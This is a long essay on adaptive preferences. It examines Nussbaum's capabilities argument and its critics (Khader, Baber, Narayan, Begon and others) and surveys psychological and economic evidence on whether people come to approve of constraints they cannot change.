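2. If preferences count for nothing, we ignore what people have learned from living their own lives.
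3. So we should give weight to people's preferences, but we need some way to correct or exclude the bad ones.
4. Correcting only errors of fact and logic leaves in place many preferences that come from fear, habit or low self-worth.
5. Any procedure that removes those preferences relies on values of its own.
6. So we need some account of which goods are central to human life, and we should defend it openly.

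The first premise is directed at subjective welfarism. Nussbaum says a welfarist must leave Jayamma's wages as they are because Jayamma has accepted them. But Jayamma may well have preferred equal pay and thought it pointless to ask for it. A welfarist who counted that preference could support a change. Nussbaum's objection works better against people who measure preferences by complaints or choices. It also works better against welfarism when someone sincerely prefers the worse arrangement or has never thought of a better one.

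The second premise is directed against platonism. A platonist would give no weight to the Mahabubnagar women's happiness with the improvements. Nussbaum thinks their experience should count, and not only because it may be informative. She thinks politics should come from people and what matters to them, so she considers it disrespectful to leave their desires out.

Nussbaum bases her case for the fourth and fifth premises on attempts by economists and philosophers to repair welfarism. Harsanyi's test for "true" preferences requires, among other things, a state of mind suited to rational choice. Nussbaum asks whether Vasanti was in such a state when she was terrified of how she would survive without her husband. If we say she wasn't, we are judging that people should choose without fear, and logic alone doesn't establish that. Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice because,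 he argues, utilitarians treat everyone as a member of one moral community. A sadist can be well informed and consistent, so Harsanyi needs a moral reason to exclude the sadist's preferences.

Brandt tried harder to keep values out of his cognitive psychotherapy, but Nussbaum thinks he also failed. One of his examples is a rich man who grew up poor and fatherless in the Depression and still wears second-hand clothes and eats stale bread, to his family's distress. Brandt expects therapy to weaken the man's exaggerated desire to save. Nussbaum replies that nobody can call the desire exaggerated without some idea of how much a person ought to care about money.

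Nussbaum makes the point most clearly with an example from SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women. Its members made videos of poor women doing new things, such as working as health workers, and women who watched them gained the confidence to try the same. Other videos could also change what women want, by teaching them to stay indoors or to believe that they were made for abuse. Nussbaum thinks that we regard only the SEWA videos as correcting women's preferences because we already believe that self-respect and earning a living are good. She could similarly tell the sceptic about the Mahabubnagar programme that it was an improvement because clean water and food are good for people, whoever taught them to ask for these things.

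The step from the fifth premise to the conclusion is the most doubtful. A procedure may rely on values without relying on a full account of what is good for people. Someone could require only that people choose free from fear and with the relevant facts. Nussbaum replies that such a procedure is too vague to settle hard cases. The philosopher Jean Hampton's test for whether one person is exploiting another's love and care depends on each person's legitimate interests. Nussbaum says that we cannot apply this test to a family until we know, for example, whether a wife has a legitimate interest in looking for a job.

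But Nussbaum also says that we would not regard looking for a job as a central good unless women, asked under fair conditions, said it was. She had once thought of property as merely a means to other things, and she changed her mind after women in India told her how much they wanted land in their own names. So the standard she uses to judge people's preferences depends partly on people's preferences. She accepts this and says that the standard and the preferences should correct each other. If desires were entirely adaptive, this would not help, because any regime could justify itself by the desires it had produced. She thinks they are not, because some desires, such as those for food and safety, belong to human nature, and culture can only blunt them. This is more plausible for food than for some of the other things she thinks people are entitled to.

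Sen is more cautious than Nussbaum about what follows from adaptation. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum endorses his argument and concludes that a theory of justice must make some claims about what people are entitled to that do not depend on their current preferences. She complains that Sen will not say which capabilities matter most, and that his view therefore only outlines what a just society would provide. An advantage of his reluctance is that people who reject Nussbaum's choice of goods can still accept his point that contentment is a poor measure of how well someone lives.

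Critics say that feminists who argue this way are telling poor women what is good for them. Nussbaum answers that people often make the same diagnosis of themselves. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, compared India under British rule to an English country house in which Indians had the servants' quarters. He was surprised that most Indians had accepted this as natural and aspired only to become respectable servants. Nussbaum also limits what a government may do with her conclusion. It should ensure that people have certain opportunities but leave them free to ignore those opportunities, even for bad reasons.

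### What makes a preference adaptive

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never explains what makes a preference adaptive. The philosopher Serene Khader, who offers her own definition, had already complained that Nussbaum relies on examples that merely seem obvious. Nussbaum does say that adjusting to one's limits does not by itself make a preference adaptive, since a child who stops wishing to fly has done nothing regrettable. But she does not say whether every failure to want a central good is adaptive or only some are.

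The gap has practical consequences, because development workers have drawn on Nussbaum's ideas. If they wrongly decide that a woman's preference is adaptive, they may stop treating her as someone capable of running her own life. Terlazzo considers a broad definition, by which a preference is adaptive if the person fails to recognise the value of a central good. An educated nun who sees no value in sex or property might have adaptive preferences by this definition, though nobody deprived her of either. Terlazzo notes that in Nussbaum's examples, unjust deprivation causes this failure. Adding that condition would exclude the nun. But Vasanti fits neither version well, since she knew that safety from violence was valuable.

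One can defend Nussbaum's use of examples without a definition on the grounds that a single clear exception is enough to refute subjective welfarism. Similarly, one can know that a particular verdict was unfair without having a theory of fairness. A development worker has the harder job of deciding whether a particular woman is another exception. Examples are a poor guide to this when she is like Jayamma in some respects and like the nun in others.

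Terlazzo thinks a definition based on central goods would still be disrespectful, because a government that used it would be refusing to recognise some citizens' ideas of a good life as valuable. She thinks this even though Nussbaum's emphasis on opportunities rules out forcing anyone to live differently. Nussbaum could reply that any government that protects anything will treat some people's values this way. For example, a state that guarantees freedom of religion rejects the view that everyone should belong to one church.

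Both of Terlazzo's definitions require us to know which goods are central before we can call a preference adaptive, so it is circular to argue that a good is central because the people who reject it have adaptive preferences. Adaptation can at most explain why their rejection is only weak evidence that the good isn't central. This hardly matters for clean water, which the Mahabubnagar women soon wanted as much as the officials wanted it for them. It matters much more when a woman defends her obedience to her husband as part of a good life, because she and her critics disagree about which goods are central.

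## Acceptance, constrained choice, concealment and difference

A woman who accepts a bad arrangement may have adapted to it, but her acceptance may have other explanations. She may dislike the arrangement and see nothing better on offer. She may be giving up one thing she wants to keep another, or she may want something else and be afraid to say so. Her life may also be good in a way an observer does not recognise. A visitor who talks to her for ten minutes could mistake any of these for adaptation.

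Khader tried to supply the definition that she thought Nussbaum had left out. The philosopher Ann Cudd quotes it in a review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A preference is "inappropriately adaptive" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing, meaning a minimally good human life.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
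3. We believe the person might change it after examining it critically and experiencing better conditions.

This definition is narrower than Elster's because it covers only harmful preferences, and Elster's fox can live well enough without grapes. It is also wider because the person need not have given up an earlier want, and she may be rational and fully aware of what she is doing. It can therefore include the girl who never imagined going to school.

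Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, since she does not want to portray people as mere victims. But without a causal requirement, her definition may cover too much. A poor woman who smokes heavily, and who might stop if she moved somewhere better and thought harder about her health, seems to meet all three of its conditions, even if rich women smoke for the same reasons. The last condition also makes the diagnosis partly a prediction. If we think a woman would keep a harmful preference however good her circumstances became, we cannot call it adaptive in Khader's sense.

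Khader warns that outsiders tend to make three mistakes when they look for adaptive preferences. They "psychologize the structural", treating a choice among poor options as a sign of what the person wants most. They misread trade-offs that circumstances impose, because they think of flourishing as a single quantity and miss that someone is giving up one part of it to protect another. They also confuse difference with deprivation.

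### Making the best of bad options

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most of the women in Nussbaum's examples had not adapted their preferences. In her view, Jayamma most wanted a better job, but preferred doing her existing job without anger to doing it with anger. Since she could not get a better job, it made sense to avoid getting upset. Baber considers it highly speculative to infer, as Nussbaum does, that Jayamma had no sense of being wronged.

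One way to find out would have been to ask Jayamma about the better job while it was still out of reach. If she was making the best of things, she would presumably have said that she would take a promotion if women could ever get one. If she had adapted, she might have said that such jobs were not worth having.

Baber relies instead on what people do when their options improve. She thinks the women near Mahabubnagar had preferred clean water all along, because they asked for it once they learned they might get it. She contrasts them with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the Swedish prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. She later said that in such a situation "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way". Baber accepts this as a real change of preference, but thinks such changes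 are rare.

Taking an option when it appears does not prove that a person wanted it all along. Elster expects the fox to want the grapes again once he can reach them, because resignation tends to fade. Baber says this fox never stopped preferring grapes. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, so a fox who would jump for the grapes prefers them even while he calls them sour. She and Elster therefore disagree partly about what "preference" means.

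The definition matters more for Baber's defence of preference utilitarianism, the view that people are better off when they get something higher in their own ranking of outcomes. She compares the women to a dieter who no longer craves cheese but would still choose it over tofu if it weren't fattening. Losing the craving spares the dieter some frustration, but a low-calorie Stilton would be better still. In the same way, Jayamma is badly off because she has something low in her ranking, even if she has stopped yearning for anything higher. A utilitarian can therefore recommend better jobs for women without relying on a list of goods that everyone ought to want.

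A utilitarian who reasons like this cannot rely on what people say or do now, and has to estimate what they would choose if they knew more. This is easy for clean water but much harder for a woman who believes that wives should obey, because Baber counts ignorance of other moral codes as something information would correct. A critic could reply that teaching the woman a different code is closer to converting her than to informing her. Nussbaum's objection to Harsanyi, that his test for "true" preferences relies on values of its own, seems to apply here too.

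### Trading one good for another

Khader gives the example of a woman who risks HIV infection by having unprotected sex with her husband. She does not want to anger him, and if she refused, she might lose her income and physical safety. An observer who thought only about infection might conclude that she did not care about her health or could not stand up for herself. Cudd finds the example odd because physical safety could easily be the most important part of flourishing. On that reading, the woman accepts a possible later death from HIV to avoid starvation or assault now. Whichever good matters most, nothing in the example suggests that she is indifferent to HIV.

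The way to detect a trade-off is to ask whether the woman would still take the risk if she could have her own income and somewhere safe to live without it. Vasanti's life provided something like this test. Baber points out that Vasanti stayed with her husband because she expected to be homeless otherwise, and that when her own family took her in, she chose a home without beatings.

In *Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) argues that Western feminists often imagine women elsewhere either as prisoners of patriarchy, who have every custom forced on them, or as its dupes, who agree with all of it. Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public, and who fit neither picture.

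Many of these women complained that the burqa made them dizzy in hot weather and that they tripped into drains because they could not see properly. They joked that it made them look like water buffaloes. They knew that seclusion had limited their education, and called themselves "frogs in a well". But many also considered the burqa part of who they were, and cared about their reputation and the approval of their elders. Some found it useful, because a woman could tell her husband she was going to the bazaar, go to the cinema with a friend, and pass him in the street without him recognising her.

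Narayan describes such women as choosing a "bundle of elements" that they lack the power to undo. She calls this "bargaining with patriarchy", which is also the title of a 1988 article by the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti. In Kandiyoti's account, women go along with patriarchal norms because this brings them security, respectability and the prospect of more authority when they are older. Narayan adds that people may judge their situation more realistically when the oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. She knew women in India who gave in to strong pressure to accept arranged marriages and, in her judgment, clearly understood what they were agreeing to and why.

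Narayan's evidence is good reason to think that these women had not simply absorbed their culture's view of the veil. It is less clear whether they had formed their own view of what they gained by wearing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, the women valued veiling partly because it signified modesty and gave them a higher standing than other Muslim women. They may have bargained shrewdly with their community, but it had also taught them to value the standing they got in return.

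Philosophers also disagree about whether a forced trade-off should ever count as an adaptive preference. Khader thinks that a rational choice can still come from an inappropriately adaptive preference, in which case she would change only the conditions. Cudd asks why we should call these preferences adaptive when only the options are bad. A thesis called *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes a similar argument about a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. The mother knows that child marriage is harmful, but she cannot feed the girl and sees a husband with money as the only way to keep her alive. If aid workers call her preference adaptive, they may wrongly discount what she tells them. This seems right about the mother, but her good reasons do not make the marriage acceptable for the daughter, who may have had no say in it.

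Still, a trade-off and a changed preference can occur together. In two experiments in Ethiopia, Anderberg, Cassidy and colleagues (2025), in *Intimate partner violence and women's economic preferences*, asked randomly chosen women to recall specific acts of abuse before making choices between the present and the future. Among women who had experienced violence, those who received the prompt were significantly more impatient than similar women who did not. Women also became more patient when a treatment reduced the violence against them. Leaving a violent husband often means hardship now for the sake of a better life later, so violence may make women less willing to leave by making them more impatient. A woman's choice to stay would then partly reflect what the violence had done to her preferences, as well as the options it had left her. This differs from sour grapes because she need not think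 any less of a life without him.

### Hiding what one wants

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's preferences in public because of social pressure. Unlike the fox in the sour grapes fable, the person knows what she wants. If many people do this, each may wrongly believe that the others sincerely hold the views they express. In Saudi Arabia, for example, men underestimated other men's support for women working outside the home.

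The obvious test is to compare what people say in public with what they say in private. Raza and Pals did something close to this with two national surveys in Pakistan, from 2012–13 and 2017–18. Khalil and Warner (2026) report in *Inside the Kin Network* that about 47 per cent of the women said a husband could be justified in beating his wife for at least one reason, such as going out without telling him or burning the food. But women who answered while a relative was listening had 92 per cent higher odds of accepting such violence. If 40 per cent of women accepted it when nobody was listening, for example, about 56 per cent would accept it when a relative was.

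The researchers did not randomly assign which women had a relative listening. Families that listen in on interviews may be stricter in other ways, and the women in them may sincerely hold stricter views. Concealment also cannot be the whole explanation. When nobody was listening, women were about as accepting of wife-beating as men, and in 2017–18 about 40 per cent of Pakistani men thought it justified in at least one situation.

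Baber suggests that some of the women who give such answers are reporting local rules rather than their own values. Interviewers ask whether a husband "is justified" in hitting his wife, and a woman who has never encountered another moral code may take this as a question about what those rules allow. Baber notes that in Nigeria the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and that across several African countries education and wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. She thinks educated women are more likely to distinguish what their community permits from what is right. The figures fit her explanation, but they would look much the same if education changed women's values. Interviewers could test between these explanations by asking a woman what most people in her village think and then what she herself thinks.

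Concealment may also turn into adaptation over time. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) argues that for women who live by deceit, the distinction between rational choice and rationalisation becomes unclear. A wife who has praised her husband's decisions for twenty years to avoid conflict may no longer be sure which of them she agrees with.

### Valuing a different but good life

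Disabled people often say that their lives are good, and others often assume they have merely adapted to misfortune. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that Nussbaum's theory supports this assumption. On Barnes's reading, the theory treats a preference for life without a central good, such as physical health, as adaptive, so a disabled person who lacks such a good and likes her life as it is has an adaptive preference. Barnes thinks we have reason to distrust preferences that social wrongs have produced, such as those of an abused wife. But she considers disability a fact about the person, like sex or sexuality. Being gay in a hostile society can make a man's life harder, but we do not dismiss his contentment with being gay as a coping mechanism.

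The philosopher Jessica Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, replies that Barnes misunderstands what deaf and blind people lack. Begon argues that the central capability is to use one's senses, which doesn't require all five. Barnes herself quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, describing a world built of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". Begon thinks deaf people lose central capabilities mainly because of how others treat them, for instance when schools concentrate on lip-reading at the expense of the rest of their education. But she thinks chronic pain and severe paralysis would take away central capabilities even in a perfectly fair society.

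Begon also distinguishes two senses in which a preference might be called adaptive. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. Suppose a deaf man has never been able to get meaningful work and has come to think that work is unimportant. This may be a rational attitude that suits his circumstances, so it need not be well-being adaptive. But it gives us no reason to deny that deaf people are entitled to the chance to work, so it is justice adaptive. Conversely, a deaf person's preference for a life without music might be a poor guide to her own interests, but nobody has treated her unjustly by failing to provide music.

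Begon decides whether a preference is justice adaptive by asking whether the person had the relevant central capability when forming it. She thinks this avoids a circularity in Nussbaum's theory, in which only people who already value the central goods can help decide what they are. On Begon's view, people who have had an opportunity and rejected it must be heard. Some circularity remains, because somebody still has to decide which opportunities a person must have had before their opinion counts.

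If comparing two lives requires experience of both, most hearing people who pity the deaf are also poorly placed to say that deaf lives are worse, because they have never been deaf. Someone who lost her hearing at thirty can compare the two, although she may have adapted to deafness since.

Disabled people's complaints are also useful evidence. Begon quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that deaf people insist that sign language is as valuable as speech and do not ask to be compensated for being unable to hear. Few disabled people say they like the stigma and exclusion in their lives. Elster thought that people who want many things they cannot get are not in the habit of adapting, so a deaf woman who campaigns for interpreters and better schools is credible when she says she has no wish to hear.

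### Asking the people concerned

Khader thinks that people who have adapted usually fail to want some goods but insist on others, as Jayamma did with her wages and her bodily integrity. She rejects the view, which she attributes to Sen and Nussbaum among others, that such people generally fail to want what is good for them or to feel entitled to it. Cudd agrees that this selectivity matters but doubts that the other theorists had missed it, and Nussbaum herself recorded this side of Jayamma's character.

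Selectivity gives outsiders somewhere to start, because someone already fighting for one part of a good life may be willing to consider whether she deserves another. Khader's method, which she calls deliberative perfectionism, begins with a vague and minimal idea of flourishing that she thinks people in most cultures could accept. Development workers then discuss with people what flourishing would involve in their own lives, what stands in the way and what to do about it. The discussion should also expose many mistaken diagnoses, since the woman who risks HIV, for example, could explain what would happen if she refused her husband.

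This depends on her being willing to explain it. A villager who hopes for a loan has a reason to agree with the person who can arrange it, so the deliberation itself may produce preference falsification. Khader also admits that some people still do not prefer flourishing after discussion, and that these are the hard cases for her theory. Cudd suggests considering how such preferences harm other people by reinforcing oppression.

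Cudd's main objection is to Khader's claim that adaptive preferences are not autonomy deficits. Khader argues that regarding these preferences as less than fully a woman's own would lead us to encourage her to abandon her existing values, which would be morally objectionable. Cudd replies that this argument draws a metaphysical conclusion from moral premises. Telling a woman that her preference isn't really hers may be disrespectful, but that doesn't show that the preference is her own. Cudd concedes that she is simplifying, and her objection does not affect Khader's other argument, in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), that theories of autonomy pick out the wrong preferences and that identifying adaptive ones requires a theory of the good.

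People without philosophical training seem closer to Khader on this point. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Feiertag and colleagues surveyed lay opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence. Participants often thought she had adaptive attitudes, but tended to see those attitudes as rational, free and reflective of her identity. Changing the cultural setting of the story did not affect their answers. Some tended to blame the woman, and judgments varied with participants' gender and politics. The survey cannot show whether women in this position are free, but it suggests that insisting on a victim's freedom does not always respect her, since people may find it easier to blame someone they think chose freely.

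### One refusal, five explanations

Suppose a garment factory opens near a village, and a married woman tells an interviewer that she would rather stay home than work there.

| Why she might say this | What would help to show it |
|---|---|
| The factory is dangerous and pays badly, and there are no other jobs. | She says that she would take a safe, well-paid job, and does so if one appears. |
| She would like the wages, but her husband's family would shun her. | She takes the job if the family drops its objection. |
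| She wants the job, but her mother-in-law is listening. | She gives a different answer in private. |
| She values raising her children and running the household more than paid work. | She can say what she gives up by not working, and she still refuses a good job that her family would accept. |
| She once wanted to work, the family forbade it, and she has since decided that factory women are bad mothers. | She used to speak differently about such work, and her low opinion of it began after the family refused. |

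An interviewer should first speak to the woman alone, because the other tests depend on honest answers. If she then refused a good job offer that her family accepted, that would rule out several explanations. But a woman who loves running her household and a woman who has adapted to her limited options might both refuse, at least at first. The best evidence is then how each came to her view, and whether she can describe a working woman's life without belittling it. A month's trial at the factory might not settle the question, because a woman who enjoyed it might have recovered an old wish or learned something new about factory work.

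Khader and Elster could reach different verdicts even if they knew all the facts. Elster would call the last woman's preference adaptive because she came to disparage something she could not have. Khader would agree only if staying at home was also incompatible with a minimally good life, which it may not be if the household is safe and has enough to eat. Begon would ask whether the woman had a real chance of paid work when she formed her view. If she didn't, her refusal should not count as evidence that her neighbours can do without that chance, even if staying at home suits her well.

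## Evidence on whether people come to approve of what they cannot change

The fox is invented, and so is the villager who decides that factory women are bad mothers after her family stops her from working. Mongin complained in 1991 that nobody had tested Elster's claim that such people overshoot. But psychologists had by then spent decades studying something close to sour grapes, in experiments where people choose one thing and give up another, or argue for a policy they dislike. Others have since tracked opinions as a new law takes effect. Economists have followed people through years of poverty and measured attitudes in places that a new influence has just reached.

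All of these researchers have difficulty telling adaptation from other causes of a changed answer. People who adapt will speak differently about an option once it has closed, but so will people who have learned something, who want to please the interviewer, or whose first answer was careless.

### Choosing one thing and thinking less of the other

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked 225 female students at the University of Minnesota to rate eight manufactured articles, supposedly for consumer research. As payment, each student chose between two articles she had rated, then rated them again with the articles out of sight. In experiments of this kind, people tend to think more highly of what they chose and less highly of what they turned down. Psychologists attribute this to the cognitive dissonance of giving up something good. The students resemble the fox, but unlike him they could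 have had what they turned down.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this design can produce the same result when nobody has changed their mind. In a common version, a participant ranks fifteen items, chooses between the ones she ranked seventh and ninth, and then ranks all fifteen again. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people rank print A two places above print B, but their first rankings are imprecise. 75 of them actually like A better by four places and 25 like B better by four, which averages to the two places they reported. Everyone then chooses the print they really like better and ranks accurately the second time. Among the 75, A goes from two places ahead to four, so the chosen print gains two places. Among the 25, B goes from two places behind to four ahead, so the chosen print gains six. The average gain is three places,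 and the experimenter wrongly concludes that choosing changed people's preferences.

Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. It assumes that rankings and choices both partly reflect what people like, and that rankings do so imperfectly. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the theorem is false as stated but recovered part of it.

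The experiments in the same paper do not depend on the proof. Chen and Risen asked every participant to choose between the art prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, but half the participants chose only after ranking the prints a second time, when the choice could no longer affect their rankings. The table shows how many places the chosen print gained on the rejected one between the two rankings.

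| Experiment | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 students, who made twelve choices | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 students, who made two choices | 1.94 | 0.94 |

So the print that people chose had already risen in their rankings before they chose it. In the first experiment, the order of choosing and ranking made no significant difference. In the second, where participants expected to receive the print they chose, choosing first added one place to that rise, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

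Other psychologists had reported that monkeys and small children rationalise their choices, and Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in those studies. Suppose a monkey picks A over B and then has to choose between B and a third item, C. Three of the six possible preference orders put A above B, and two of those three also put C above B. If the monkey likes the three items almost equally and its tastes never change, it should therefore reject B again about two-thirds of the time. A researcher who expects an even split will mistake the extra rejections for evidence that the monkey came to like B less because it had rejected it.

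Researchers have since corrected the design in various ways. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of d = 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations. If two groups differ by 0.40, the average member of the higher group scores above about 66 per cent of the lower group. They found no evidence that selective publication explained the result. Making a choice therefore seems to change people's preferences, though by less than the older studies suggested.

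The change can also affect what people choose later. Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other one as their choice. In a second round, participants more often chose the faces they had originally rejected, and they later rated those faces as more attractive. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply here, because the experimenter, not the participant's taste, determined which face the participant thought she had picked.

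The effect seems to disappear when people can see exactly what an option is worth. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) offered participants in Britain a choice between a lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse. This let the researchers decide at random who would take the first lottery and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone. Participants then chose between the first lottery and a new one, with real money at stake. Those who had taken the first lottery earlier and those who had rejected it now chose it almost equally often. However, the earlier choice was so easy that nobody had to give up anything attractive, and dissonance is supposed to come from giving up something attractive. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that choosing alone creates a preference, but not against sour grapes.

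People's opinions about a decent life or a good marriage are probably vague, more like their opinions of art prints than of lotteries with stated prizes and odds. If vague values are easier to revise, we should expect people to adapt theirs to their culture.

### Failing, and going along

The fox tried to get the grapes and failed. Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, recreated this situation in six experiments with 1,304 participants. In most of them, the researchers randomly gave people good or poor feedback on a practice trial of a cognitive test. In another, the feedback was about their academic performance. People told they had done badly expected a later success to make them less happy than people told they had done well expected. But when the researchers gave everyone a top score on the real test, the two groups were equally happy.

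This is the closest laboratory match to the fable, and because the feedback was random, differences in taste or ability cannot explain the result. It also suggests that the fox is partly making a bad forecast, since he would enjoy the grapes as much as anyone if he got them but expects to enjoy them less. A girl who has failed at school and says she would not care about a diploma may be making the same mistake. But the participants had lost very little, and within the session they got what they had dismissed, so people who lose a career or a country may react quite differently.

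People also go along with arrangements they dislike. Dissonance theory predicts they will come to approve of what they are doing, especially if they feel they agreed to it freely. Psychologists usually test this by asking students to write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. In 1983, an experiment with thirty students found a very large effect (d = 2.40). Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated a modified version of that experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024).

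Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some students that they could refuse and simply told others to write. A third group wrote about other topics a university committee might look into. Students reminded that they could refuse ended up no more favourable to the policy than those told to write (d = −0.03). Both groups were more favourable than the third group, with a difference of d = 0.26 for the students reminded that they could refuse.

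The essays made students slightly less hostile to higher fees, but the students remained firmly opposed. On the nine-point scale, those who felt free to refuse finished with an average of 2.60, those who followed instructions with 2.66, and those who had a neutral topic with 2.14. Weeks earlier, all three groups had averaged about 1.6.

It is also unclear whether discomfort caused the change. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others. But among those who had felt free to refuse, the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy afterwards. This may only be because the strongest opponents hated the task most. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, that people who have to think of reasons for a policy find some of them persuasive. If so, having children recite the case for their culture's customs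 could lead to some approval of those customs, whether or not the children feel any conflict.

Some psychologists objected that the replication did not justify such doubts about the method. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that underpowered studies are widespread in dissonance research. A further project, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, uses data from 3,822 of the participants to examine whether the effect depends on how individualistic people or their societies are. Earlier studies had found that Japanese participants rationalised their own choices less than Westerners did, but most research on this question used the free-choice design that Chen and Risen criticised.

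### When a restriction becomes certain

Unlike failures, laws and customs bind everyone at once, and people can anticipate them. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports two studies in which people judged political outcomes more desirable when they thought them more likely. These people were not responsible for the outcomes, so they cannot have been justifying their own choices.

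Restrictions often provoke resentment instead, and this seems to depend on how final they are. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told some participants that a restriction would definitely take effect and others that it might not. Compared with a control group, people who thought the restriction was certain viewed it more favourably and cared less about the freedom they would lose. People who thought it might not take effect viewed it less favourably and cared more about that freedom.

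The two reactions fit Elster's theory well, since wanting something is most frustrating when there is no prospect of getting it. They also fit Mill's observation that subjects of a long-established power complain about its abuses but not about the power itself. The finding makes it harder to learn from people's approval, because the same person might defend an arrangement she thinks is permanent and attack it once she hears it could change, without learning anything new about its merits.

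Outside the laboratory, Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied three changes that people knew were coming: San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, Ontario's ban on smoking in certain places, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case, people rationalised the new situation more in the days just after it began than in the days just before. According to Laurin, "we immediately start to find ways of twisting our perceptions" to feel better (quoted in Association for Psychological Science, *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, 2018).

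The main strength of these studies is the short interval, which gave people little time to find out how well a policy works. Favourable news coverage at the time might explain a single change, but it is less likely to explain all three. But a comparison over a few days cannot show whether the effect lasts. Some people may also have taken the start of the ban as a sign that others approved of it and adjusted what they said.

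### Whether the worst off defend the system most

Kay and Jost drew on system justification theory, which Jost and others had developed. It holds that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair, legitimate and desirable. Its boldest prediction is that poor people will sometimes defend the system even more strongly than rich people do. Rich people can defend the system and their own interests at the same time, but poor people who defend it have to explain why it treats them badly, and defending it more strongly is one way to resolve that conflict. If this is right, approval of a system is least trustworthy among the people it treats worst.

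The evidence for this claim is poor. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested it on large US and international surveys, using measures such as trust in the government and the police. On average, low-status people supported the system less than high-status people did, or about equally. A country's inequality and civil liberties also did not affect the result as the dissonance explanation predicts. FORRT's entry for *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, the 2003 paper that reported the effect, lists Brandt's test as a failed replication.

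Later surveys have had conflicting results, perhaps because people can judge one part of a system differently from another. Among 6,162 New Zealanders, for example, Asians and Pacific Islanders thought relations between ethnic groups were fairer than Europeans did, but they did not defend the political system more than Europeans did. Māori supported it least.

Brandt's results count against presuming that a poor person's approval of an arrangement must be a defence mechanism. A critic who wants to discount that approval needs evidence about that person, or at least about that arrangement. Some disadvantaged people may still adapt. If an arrangement treats one group much worse than another and both trust it about equally, their equal trust needs explaining. The worse-off group may have lowered its expectations, or both groups may have learned the same civic lessons at school.

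### Getting used to poverty

In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) tested whether people who stay poor for long enough stop minding, as Sen's example of the contented poor man suggests. They used surveys that followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people were poor, and fell further the poorer they were. There was little evidence that it recovered while they stayed poor. They could not identify any way of becoming poor that would explain this, so the result does not seem to come from one especially unhappy group, such as people who lost their jobs.

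The German surveys are much better evidence than the 1944 survey of widows near Calcutta, which asked people about their health only once. The German researchers questioned the same people repeatedly, so they could see whether anyone's answers improved as poverty continued. Their findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people readily come to accept material deprivation.

The German data are much weaker evidence about Sen's own cases. An adult who becomes poor in Germany usually remembers something better and sees more prosperous people every day. The women near Mahabubnagar had never known clean water, and neither had their neighbours. Life satisfaction is also different from approval. A man may be dissatisfied with his life and still think he deserves no more than he has, in which case he has adapted his sense of what is fair.

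### What people say after meeting another view

Surveys of women's attitudes to wife-beating, like those in Pakistan, record opinions at one time, so they cannot show whether a woman would have thought differently if she had grown up elsewhere. One way to investigate this is to study places where people have recently encountered a different view.

Jensen and Oster (2007), in *The Power of TV*, compared rural Indian villages as cable television reached some of them and not others. They found that after cable arrived, women reported more autonomy and were less likely to call wife-beating acceptable or say they preferred sons. Women also had fewer children, mainly because they waited longer between births, and more girls enrolled in school. Some of the effects were as large as the differences associated with about five more years of education. They argued that attitudes had not already been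 changing faster in the villages that got cable.

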